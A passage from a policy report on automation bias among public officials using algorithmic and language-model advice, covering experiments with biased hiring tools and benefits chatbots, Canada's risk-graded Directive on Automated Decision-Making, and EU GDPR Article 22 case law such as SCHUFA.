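That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because both the participants and the date changed between the second study and the third. Civil servants might have given the same answers before the scandal, because of their training or because they guessed that the survey was testing them for prejudice. The effect in the second study could also have been partly due to chance.

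If the scandal is the explanation, it must mainly have made officials alert to discrimination. In the second study, people followed advice selectively whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, so an official who had learned only to distrust algorithms would still have been too ready to believe an expert's low prediction for a minority teacher.

The explanation also implies that selective adherence should return as memories of the scandal fade, and that officials in countries without such a scandal should show it now. There is some evidence that officials are susceptible to it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, cites a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their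 professional judgment. An experienced official who has studied a case has good reason to be more confident if the computer independently reaches the same conclusion. But such trust is a fault when her own view is a stereotype, or when she and the computer both rely on the same bad record.

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a follow-up to test whether people follow advice less selectively when they are accountable for their decision from the start. If they do, a department could use accountability to produce some of the caution that the scandal may have produced.

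### Overseers of a discriminatory tool

Gaudeul and colleagues tested whether human oversight stops a biased tool from discriminating. Most of them work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of some borrowed money to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

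Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair tool and a third from the generic one. The screen showed the tool's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told the group with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

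The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as readily as the fair one, but did not follow either closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the tool every time.

The tools still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. The fair tool removed that preference, while the generic tool led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair tool did not remove the nationality bias, because Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians whatever the tool advised.

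Even weak influence can skew decisions if it always pushes the same way. Suppose overseers choose between a man and an equally qualified woman 1,000 times, and would pick 500 of each without advice. If a tool recommends the man every time and they follow it 55% of the time, they choose 550 men and 450 women. A manager who sees 450 overrides in the log may conclude that the overseers are thinking for themselves. She would find the problem only by counting how many men and women they chose.

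Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair tool partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when its advice matched them. But in their data those preferences had the same weight in all three groups, so people's own preferences led them to discriminate about as much with AI as without it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc worry about a different kind of selective adherence, in which a machine's apparent objectivity lets people act more on their prejudices.

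EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that, although the participants were not civil servants and had only a few euros at stake. It suggests putting more effort into the tool itself and into monitoring outcomes. Removing gender and nationality from the models to make them fairer cut their measured accuracy from about 91% to 85%, but an agency can see that loss and decide whether to accept it. In interviews, professionals asked for guidance on when to override the tool and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

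A University of Washington experiment found that people copied an AI tool's bias when choosing job candidates, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified. They could therefore follow the biased advice without choosing weaker candidates, and they saw no evidence against it. A tool probably has the most influence over close decisions like these, and reviewers are least likely to notice it there, because each choice is defensible on its own.

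### Chatbot answers for benefits caseworkers

While the Dutch and Joint Research Centre experiments used predictions and grades, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested suggestions like those a language model gives. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities who help people apply for food stamps, the American benefit for buying food. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules without looking anything up. For 94 of them, a chatbot's suggestion appeared beside every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong.

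| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots raised the average score, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers often didn't know the answer. But on roughly the easiest third of questions, a wrong suggestion cut the share of right answers by two-thirds. If 75 caseworkers in 100 would have been right unaided, only 25 were right after seeing the bad advice. An average improvement can therefore hide new mistakes on routine matters, where a supervisor is least likely to look for them.

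With the best chatbots, caseworkers had the opposite problem and relied on them too little. They would have scored at least 96% by copying the chatbots' suggestions, but they averaged 76%. On the hardest questions, they scored only 65% even when every suggestion was right, compared with 22% unaided. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau". Caseworkers accepted some bad suggestions and rejected some good ones because they could not tell them apart well enough.

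Only 63% of participants passed an attention check. The researchers kept the rest in the main results, arguing that real caseworkers are distracted too, and found a similar pattern without them. They also tested the real chatbot that had inspired the study, which got 85% of the questions right. At that level of accuracy, caseworkers in the experiment were already doing slightly worse than the machine they were supposed to check.

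The caseworkers in the experiment could not open the manual, ask a colleague or question the client, which is how a person finds out that an answer is wrong. They therefore had little to add except their memory of the rules, so the result doesn't mean the charities should remove them.

### When the model is usually wrong

A 2026 experiment by French and Italian researchers used a model that usually got the questions wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the researchers chose it so that nobody could describe relying on it as sensible delegation.

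| | Admitted not knowing | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 44% | 27% |
| With AI | 3% | 9% |
| With AI and payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% |

OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) reports that participants' confidence more than doubled. Wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%, if the percentages are shares of the same set of answers.

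The fall in admissions of ignorance is the more worrying result for a department, because an official who says "I don't know" sends the question to a lawyer or a statistician. If she already has a fluent answer, she has no reason to consult them, and she confidently passes any error up the hierarchy without a specialist having checked it.

The experiment shows how people behave with a bad model, and officials using a better one would make fewer mistakes overall. But even a good model is usually wrong on some subjects, and the official may not know which ones.

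### A well-liked tool that made no difference in Colorado

For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with state officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to send them written questions. The researchers trained language models on past claims to suggest topics and draft the questions, which officials could edit or delete.

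A randomised trial on real past cases compared questions from the model alone, from officials using the model, and from officials working unaided. Quality reviewers assessed the results. Officials liked the tool, and the questions were substantially better than those in the historical records. But officials in the trial who worked without the tool did just as well and were just as fast.

Without the unaided group in the Colorado trial, a before-and-after comparison would have made the tool appear responsible for an improvement that probably came from the trial itself, since people tend to take more care when they know that reviewers will assess their work. The British trials of Copilot relied heavily on users' opinions. In Colorado, users' opinions were favourable but did not reflect the outcome. The Colorado tool may have made officials more consistent with one another, which would help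 claimants somewhat, because their result can depend on who handles the case.

Language models can also correct people's mistakes. The Behavioural Insights Team surveyed 3,793 British and American adults in August 2025 for *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025). In a scenario about choosing a meeting room, help from a language model significantly reduced the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. Governments show this bias on a larger scale, and an official could ask a model to argue for cancelling a project that her department has spent years defending. However, a result from a hypothetical choice of meeting room is weak evidence that the minister would cancel the project.

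### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with an expert's, while Gosciak and colleagues compared it with no advice. An official could treat a chatbot's advice exactly as she treats a colleague's and still do worse than she would with no advice.

Whether people can see contrary evidence also matters. The Dutch participants could see it and did not defer to the algorithm more than to an expert. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their own knowledge, and wrong suggestions misled many of them. The Allegheny call screeners who noticed faulty scores had just listened to the caller. In a clearance chain, normally only the drafter has seen the contrary evidence.

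An official given only a score has to look elsewhere for reasons to accept or reject it, while written advice contains its own reasons. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Briefing a minister is a different task from persuading a donor, but the result suggests that senior officials who clear a paper because its argument convinced them have learned little about whether it is true.

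People under time pressure are more likely to accept machine advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, in which people skipped independent checks most often when they had a lot to attend to. Laboratory results may understate how much advice a private secretary would let through while clearing a minister's box in the evening, because she has dozens of tasks and a participant in a short online survey has only one.

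Higher stakes might make an official more careful. Payment nearly doubled accuracy in the French and Italian experiment, but only to 16%, well below the accuracy of people working without AI. The risk to an official's reputation could have a stronger effect than a few euros. But she may also think it safer to follow a tool that her department bought than to overrule it and be wrong alone.

The difference between citizens and officials as subjects is the hardest of these to interpret, because the Dutch experiment is the only one here that gave both groups the same test, and the scandal came between the two tests. Professional experience didn't protect the Los Angeles caseworkers, who averaged about four years in the job, or the bankers and recruiters in Italy and Germany. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the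 interface and who is accountable. A department therefore can't apply an error rate from one of these studies to its own briefings.

### Warnings, explanations and deciding first

Government tools often include a notice telling users to check the output. The Joint Research Centre experiment gives little reason to rely on such notices, since professionals warned that a generic tool might lead them to discriminate followed it as readily as others followed the fair tool. However, the experiment did not isolate the warning's effect, because no group used the generic tool without it. Such a group might have followed the tool even more.

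*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, also summarises research on people. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, experimenters report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

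One way to reconcile those findings is that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. A link to the relevant page of an evaluation lets an official check a claim in two minutes instead of repeating the search, whereas a description of how the model weighs its inputs doesn't help her find out whether a particular answer is wrong. The case for source links is good but indirect, because none of these experiments compared briefings with and without them. Links also help only if someone opens them, and an official who sees a row of citations may feel that she doesn't need to.

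Making people decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. A caseworker could record her own view of a claim before opening the recommendation. This takes time, because she has to do the work the tool was supposed to save, so it suits a sample of cases or the most serious ones. It is harder to apply to a submission, because the reader often has no view until she has read it. A team leader could still write down what he expects an evaluation to say before he reads the model's summary of it, then look up anything that surprises him.

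All these measures can go too far. Suppose a share *a* of a tool's suggestions is right. A reviewer reaches the right answer on a share *r* of those, and on a share *d* of the cases where the tool is wrong. Her overall accuracy is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*d*. Suppose a stern warning raises *d* from 20% to 40%, but also makes her reject more good advice, so that *r* falls from 90% to 85%.

| Tool's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy without the warning | With the warning |
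|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 67% |
| 80% | 76% | 76% |
| 95% | 87% | 83% |

The same warning helps if the tool is poor but does harm if it is good, so a department can't tell which effect to expect unless it knows how accurate its tool is on the task in question. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, though an invented study in a cabinet paper may do far more damage than needlessly rejecting a sound suggestion. Making the source easy to check avoids most of the trade-off, because a reviewer who opens it will usually accept correct advice and reject errors.

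### Nobody has tested the whole chain

Each of these experiments shows one person a machine's output and records what that person does. None follows a piece of advice through several reviewers. *GenAI*, a forthcoming experiment on evidence summaries, does recruit Italian policymakers, but it measures what kind of summary they prefer, not whether they would catch the errors in one.

The Next Web mentions a Wharton study in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. At that rate, four reviewers working independently would let through about 41% of errors. In a real hierarchy, the team leader may rely on the drafter's check, or may read more carefully because the senior official will blame him for any errors she finds. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, so extrapolating from one reviewer to four is risky.

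Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes research in which adding a person to automated decisions made the decisions less accurate and people more willing to use them. This is one hint that a reviewer can reassure others without improving the result. A minister who sees four names on a submission may be reassured in the same way.

A department could run an experiment on its own review chain at fairly low cost. *Better Together?* randomly assigned each household to have a risk score or not, and kept it in the same group whenever somebody reported it again. A department could likewise randomly assign whole submissions instead of individual officials, using closed cases so that no real decision depended on the result. It would plant a few errors in each submission, including an invented source and a real source that contradicts the claim it is cited for. Half of the submissions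 would carry a note naming who had opened the sources, and the other half only the usual signatures. Counting the errors left after each of the four reviewers would show where the chain catches them, and whether the note makes later readers more or less careful.

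## Canada's directive: more review as the stakes rise

Canada's federal government grades automated systems by risk before officials use them. The department that wants a system answers a questionnaire, and the score determines who must approve the system, whether outside experts must examine it, and whether a person must make the final decision in each case.

The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how departments spend money and manage themselves, and the Secretariat is its staff. Departments must follow the directive as government policy, but it isn't an act of Parliament.

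The government launched the directive in March 2019 and last amended it on 24 June 2025. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest changes make systems more transparent, strengthen the accountability of senior officials and improve testing and monitoring. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a company that sells digital services to governments.

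### How answers become a score

The questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, checking the data for bias or giving people a way to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62 points, lowers its risk score by 15%.

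If *R* is the number of risk points, the final score is *R*/169, or 0.85*R*/169 with the deduction. A score of up to 25% puts the system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

The team fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, because the finished system may differ from the plan. The team publishes the second version and must update it if the system's functions or scope change.

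The score measures more than harm to people. Questions about a decision's effects, such as those on rights, health and income, are worth up to 52 points, the type of decision up to eight, and questions about data up to 55. A system with all 60 points for the decision and its effects but none for anything else would score 36%, which would put it in Level II. A real system with such serious effects would almost certainly use personal information, and so would score points elsewhere too. But a harmful system may still score lower than its effects warrant if its technology is simple, like the arithmetic Robodebt used to average incomes.

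### What each level demands

The table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft that led to the 2025 amendments. The final wording may differ in places.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of the system | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
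| Notice | Tell people that an automated system makes or assists the decision | As Level I | Also direct people to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Publish a general account of how the system works | Also give people the reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone; people can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
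| Training | Basic, for each role | Basic, for each role | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval to run the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the civil servant who runs the department, and an assistant deputy minister is a senior official responsible for a programme.

A machine may therefore decide without a person at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The 2023 version of the directive set the same rule, as does the amended version, according to Button.

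The draft mostly tightened the rules for low-risk systems. Under the 2023 version, a Level I system needed no notice, training or senior approval. The draft also relaxed some rules, for example by dropping a duty to release government-owned source code. Button says that a deputy minister must approve a Level II system, but this matches neither the 2023 version nor the draft.

A proposed addition to the directive would require departments to record complaints and human overrides, and to use them to identify problems with the system that no single case reveals. Such a record might have exposed Allegheny County's faulty scores sooner.

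Peer review and approval happen once, before the system is used, and catch different errors from the human decision that Levels III and IV require in every case. An expert who examines a model can find that it uses citizenship to predict mistakes, as the Dutch childcare benefit model did. An official who sees only one family's score can't find this, but if she reads the file, she may notice that the model has misjudged that family. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes peer review mandatory from Level II upwards, so some systems that make decisions without human involvement still get an outside review.

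### A park wedding and a residence application

Suppose one department wants a system that issues permits for small weddings in national parks, judging from each application whether the event would disturb wildlife or other visitors. Another wants a system that reads applications for permanent residence and recommends to an officer whether to approve or refuse them. The points below are invented, but the maximum points are real.

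| Risk area | Maximum points | Wedding permit | Permanent residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 5 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 5 | 11 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 7 | 38 |
| Data | 55 | 14 | 34 |
| Total | 169 | 36 | 116 |

The permit system scores 36/169, or 21%, which is Level I. With an assistant deputy minister's approval, it can issue and refuse permits without an official looking at the applications. A couple it turns down can read a general account of how the system works, but the draft doesn't require the department to explain why they were refused. They can probably choose another date or park.

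The residence system scores 69%, or 58% with the 15% deduction, and both scores fall in Level III. The deputy head has to approve it, at least one outside expert has to review it, and an officer has to make each final decision. Under the draft, an unsuccessful applicant should learn the main factors behind the system's output and how the officer used it.

If the residence system had scored slightly lower, with 98 risk points, the deduction would have cut its score from 58% to 49% and moved it to Level II. The directive would then no longer require an officer to make the decision, although immigration law still might. The deduction sensibly gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, but some of the points that earn it come from protecting personal information, which doesn't help an applicant whom the system has assessed wrongly.

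Not knowing the answers can also lower the score. Teams that don't know an answer are instructed to choose the option worth the fewest points. This is strict for questions about safeguards, since a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns little or nothing, but lenient for questions about risk, since an unknown risk adds as few points as possible. A team that should have had 98 points, but could not answer questions worth 14 of them, would have 84, which is just inside Level II.

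Very few systems are likely to reach Level IV. A system needs about 128 of the possible 169 points to get there, or about 151 if the deduction applies. Cabinet ministers on the Treasury Board will therefore seldom have to approve a system.

### Recommendations and summaries count, but policy advice doesn't

The directive applies even when an official makes the final decision. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that gives an officer a score, recommendation, summary or other information for a decision that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The guide's examples include a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action.

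The directive defines decision-making tools more broadly than British ministers do when they describe their own. A minister's assurance that caseworkers can't use the Home Office's asylum summaries to decide a claim wouldn't exempt the tool in Canada. Calling it a pilot wouldn't either, because the directive applies to pilots whose results affect real people.

The directive exempts systems that only do calculations or apply clear criteria from the law, such as a minimum age. A department might misuse this exemption, as Robodebt's managers could have done by presenting income averaging as a calculation. The directive should still have applied, since averaging replaced enquiries that officers used to make, but the department would have been the first to decide whether it did. The directive also tells departments to consult their lawyers at the concept stage, but Robodebt showed that this helps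 only if departments ask the right question.

According to the guide, the directive does not apply to some large users, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. It also excludes national security systems, though the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them.

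The directive also doesn't cover policy advice that concerns no individual. The guide lists research, programme evaluation, brainstorming and drafting documents as outside its scope, provided they don't affect anyone's rights or interests. It suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily when a system supports policy decisions. A Canadian official could therefore use a language model to draft the rural-bus submission without completing an assessment. Separate government guidance on generative AI has covered such work since September 2023, and the government added documentation requirements in February 2024.

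This is the directive's largest gap for advice to ministers. Only the permit system gets a score, even though a wedding permit matters to one couple and their guests and ending a bus grant affects everyone who relies on the buses.

One reason for this limit is that the directive exists to protect fairness in decisions about particular people and businesses. Its questionnaire suits a system that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. A minister would learn very little from the drafting tool's score about whether a particular paragraph is true.

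The line is harder to apply to a general chatbot. An official can use it to tidy up a research memo without an assessment, but the directive applies if she then asks it whether to refuse an application. A department that gives the chatbot to all its staff can't be sure how they will use it.

### 409 systems and few public assessments

In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations.

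No one seems to have published a count of how many of these systems have an impact assessment. Das and colleagues noticed few signs of completed assessments in the register. They also cite a separate tally by the Starling Centre at Western University, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a public government assessment.

Departments didn't necessarily ignore the rule in the other 96% of cases. Many government AI tools translate text or search documents and play no part in decisions about anyone. Departments also don't have to publish an assessment until a system is about to go live, and 44% of those in the register were still in development. About 39%, or 160 systems, were in production, but it is unclear how many of them needed an assessment.

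Departments could easily answer this question in the register. The fields that Das and colleagues list include each system's developer, users and data sources, but not its impact level. If departments had to link to the assessment or explain in a sentence why the system doesn't need one, anyone could count the missing assessments and challenge a doubtful exemption.

Some systems may be missing from the register. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process applications for temporary visas and study and work permits. It may be listed under another name, but an applicant who has heard of Chinook would not know which entry to check.

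### Support tools that steer officers

About 86% of the registered systems are for government staff, and many entries describe tools that help officials who still make the final decision. Das and colleagues sorted the systems by the kind of help they give and classed several as prescriptive, meaning that these systems recommend the next step or route cases.

One tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Another, at the border agency, picks out "pre-determined areas of concern" in security screening. Officers can still decide either way, but if the software highlights an employer's finances and not a former worker's complaint, an officer with a long queue may never read the complaint.

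Das and colleagues argue that such tools narrow officers' discretion by nudging them towards preferred choices, particularly when managers' performance measures reward the same choices. They argue that tools that only summarise have a similar effect, because an officer who starts from a summary checks an interpretation of the file instead of forming her own.

The border agency also uses a search tool that ranks possible matches and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag, so a traveller can't learn from it whether officers may ignore a flag or must carry out a check.

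The study relies on what departments wrote in the register, not on observation of officers at work, so it can show that a tool has features that could steer a decision, but not how often they do. The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers makes such steering plausible. The directive applies to any such tool that helps with decisions about people, however the register describes it. But a department that thinks of a tool as mere support may not realise that it has to assess the tool.

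### For and against grading systems by risk

The main argument for grading is that it sends scarce reviewers to the systems that could do the most harm, since a wrong answer about permanent residence is far more serious than one about a wedding. If the Treasury Board had to approve all 409 registered systems, its ministers would have little time for each and would probably sign most without much thought.

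Grading also settles, before anyone is in a hurry, who must review a system. A Canadian department can't use a Level III system until the deputy head approves it, however close the deadline is. This also makes it harder to keep a brief from the deputy head, as officials did with the brief on the Robodebt pilot.

In parliamentary evidence published by openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, defended the principle of matching requirements to types of harm. But she said that people trying to follow the directive wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and nobody had developed one. Without a standard, two departments can both claim to have tested for bias even if one ran a thorough trial and the other looked at a few cases.

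The most serious weakness is that departments score their own systems. The official who wants a system, perhaps because its savings are already in the budget, also answers the questions about how dangerous it is. Button notes that nobody independently verifies the impact level or enforces the directive.

Publication and peer review correct some underestimates of risk. Under the draft, outside experts examine the assessment as well as the system, so they could object to a score that looks too low. But Level I systems need no peer review, so if a department underestimates a system's risk enough to place it in Level I, no outside expert has to check the score.

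Under the draft, departments would also send the Secretariat a summary of how each system is fair and effective before it goes live, and the Secretariat would monitor how departments apply the directive. A department's summary of its own system adds little unless somebody tests it. The Secretariat could instead randomly select a tenth of the systems in production and answer the questionnaire again for each one from the evidence. That would mean about 16 assessments for the systems now in the register, or fewer if the Secretariat left out systems that don't need an assessment.

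The other weakness is that decisions at Levels III and IV may be human in name only. A witness told the House of Commons ethics committee that people often rubber-stamp a machine's decision and then claim that a human made it, according to openparliament.ca. This is the witness's opinion, but the example of the Polish job centres suggests that it can happen on a large scale.

The 2023 version required only that people intervene at specific points and that a person make the final decision. The draft would also require people to review the machine's output for accuracy and appropriateness, but it doesn't specify what an officer has to read or how much time she needs. European law deals more closely with whether the person really made the decision.

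The duty to explain refusals may do more to keep officers genuinely involved in decisions. If the department has to tell an applicant how the officer used the system's output, the officer has to be able to describe that use. If the explanation only repeats the reasons in the system's output, the applicant has good grounds to ask whether anyone read her file.

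## European law: when a recommendation counts as a decision

Suppose an official in a benefits office refuses almost every claim that a computer scores as high-risk and approves almost all the others. Her name is on each letter, but it is hard to say whether she or the computer decided. This matters because EU law restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

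The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a ruling involved assessing someone's behaviour.

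Article 22 has three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. A benefits office will usually need legal authorisation, because a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, must meet stricter conditions.

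Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one click by an official were enough to take a decision outside the article, any office could avoid the rule by having someone click to approve each result. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo reports. That did not settle whether the article applies when one organisation calculates a score and another formally makes the decision.

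### How the SCHUFA judgment treats a score

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

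The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The German judges asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met, and the CJEU found that all three were.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
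2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affected OQ.

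The CJEU treated the score as the decision, so the bank's formal approval or refusal was irrelevant to the question. The court did not ask how carefully anyone at the bank had reviewed the application.

The court's main reason was that people would otherwise have no way to get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank would be unable to because it had not calculated it. Michael McDonald was in much the same position at the American humanities endowment when he received a list of reasons without the prompt used to generate them.

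The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. In a later case, the court held in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo notes that they can't refuse just by calling these a trade secret and must put that claim to a regulator or a court.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The objection has some force, because the bank chooses the score below which it refuses applicants. The judgment also means that the same score can be a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it, but not when the bank treats it as one factor among many. A credit agency therefore has to know how its customers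 use its scores.

### A benefits office that follows the score

Suppose the benefits office's computer recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 claims, and officials refuse 196 of them. That rate is close to the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. A claimant could argue that the computer made the decision, and the office would then need a law that authorises automated refusals and protects claimants.

The office could answer that its officials read every file and usually agreed with the computer because it was usually right. SCHUFA doesn't settle this, because the German court's question already assumed that the bank drew strongly on the score. The CJEU gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether following a score 80% of the time would count as drawing strongly on it. An acceptance rate is weak evidence in any case, as the Polish job centres showed.

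If the office runs the model itself, it has the information that OQ's bank lacked, so the CJEU's worry about explanations carries less weight. That may not help the office much, since Article 22 applies to its own automated decisions anyway.

Many government scores only pick out claims for an official to check, and don't recommend a refusal. In April 2024 the government asked the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about the tools that select tax returns and benefit applications in this way. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the authority's reply that October, treats any choice by a computer with consequences for an individual as a decision. Whether Article 22 forbids that choice then depends mostly on how serious the consequences are.

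| What follows automatically from the selection | Significant in the authority's view? |
|---|---|
| The claimant has to send more information | Not normally |
| An official carries out a routine check that the claimant could expect | Not normally |
| A real mistake in the claim is more likely to come to light | Not by itself |
| Inspectors visit the claimant's home unannounced, only because of the score | It can be |
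| The office shares the risk label with other authorities, which may act on it | Probably |
| The claimant faces repeated intrusive investigations because of one old selection | Probably |

An office therefore does not need a specific law to use a score to choose which claims to check, if a person meaningfully reviews each selected claim before anything serious happens to the claimant. The office must also look for discrimination before it uses the score.

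This seems sensible for ordinary checks, but in the childcare benefits affair, Dutch parents could lose a whole year's benefit over one missing receipt. Being selected for a check was therefore dangerous even if an official then read the file. The authority allows for such cases because it accepts that a higher chance of serious consequences can be significant in itself.

Dutch law also lets public bodies automate decisions that don't involve profiling, such as awarding child benefit, where a human reviewer would add nothing. The authority accepts the exception but objects that the law leaves public bodies to design the safeguards that should constrain them. Canada's directive has a similar weakness, since departments there score their own systems.

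The authority hadn't investigated any particular tool for this advice. In January 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the CJEU's reading was stricter than the authority's, according to a letter from the junior justice minister (Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025). That August, the authority urged the tax administration to plan how it would test its selection tools against Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

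### What makes human involvement meaningful

Regulators have had to work out what a reviewer must do for her involvement to count. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft criteria on 31 March 2026 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making). The Dutch authority consulted on guidance in March 2025 and finalised it that July. Between them, the two regulators consider the reviewer's authority, information, competence and time. Some of the officials in earlier cases would have failed these tests if European law had applied to them.

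| Test | What the reviewer needs | Who would probably have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The power and discretion to change the result | McDonald, whose objections DOGE overruled |
| Information | The relevant facts about the case, as well as the machine's output | Dutch officials who saw a family's risk score without the reasons for it |
| Competence | Training in how the system works and where it goes wrong | Justin Fox, who didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI" |
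| Time | Long enough to consider the case | Polish clerks, who mostly could not consider each result |

The ICO wants the reviewer to meet its criteria in every case, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. An office that checks a random sample of 50 files out of 1,000 can estimate how often its system is wrong, but the other 950 decisions are still fully automated.

The reviewer also has to step in before the decision takes effect, while she can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as review. The office should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

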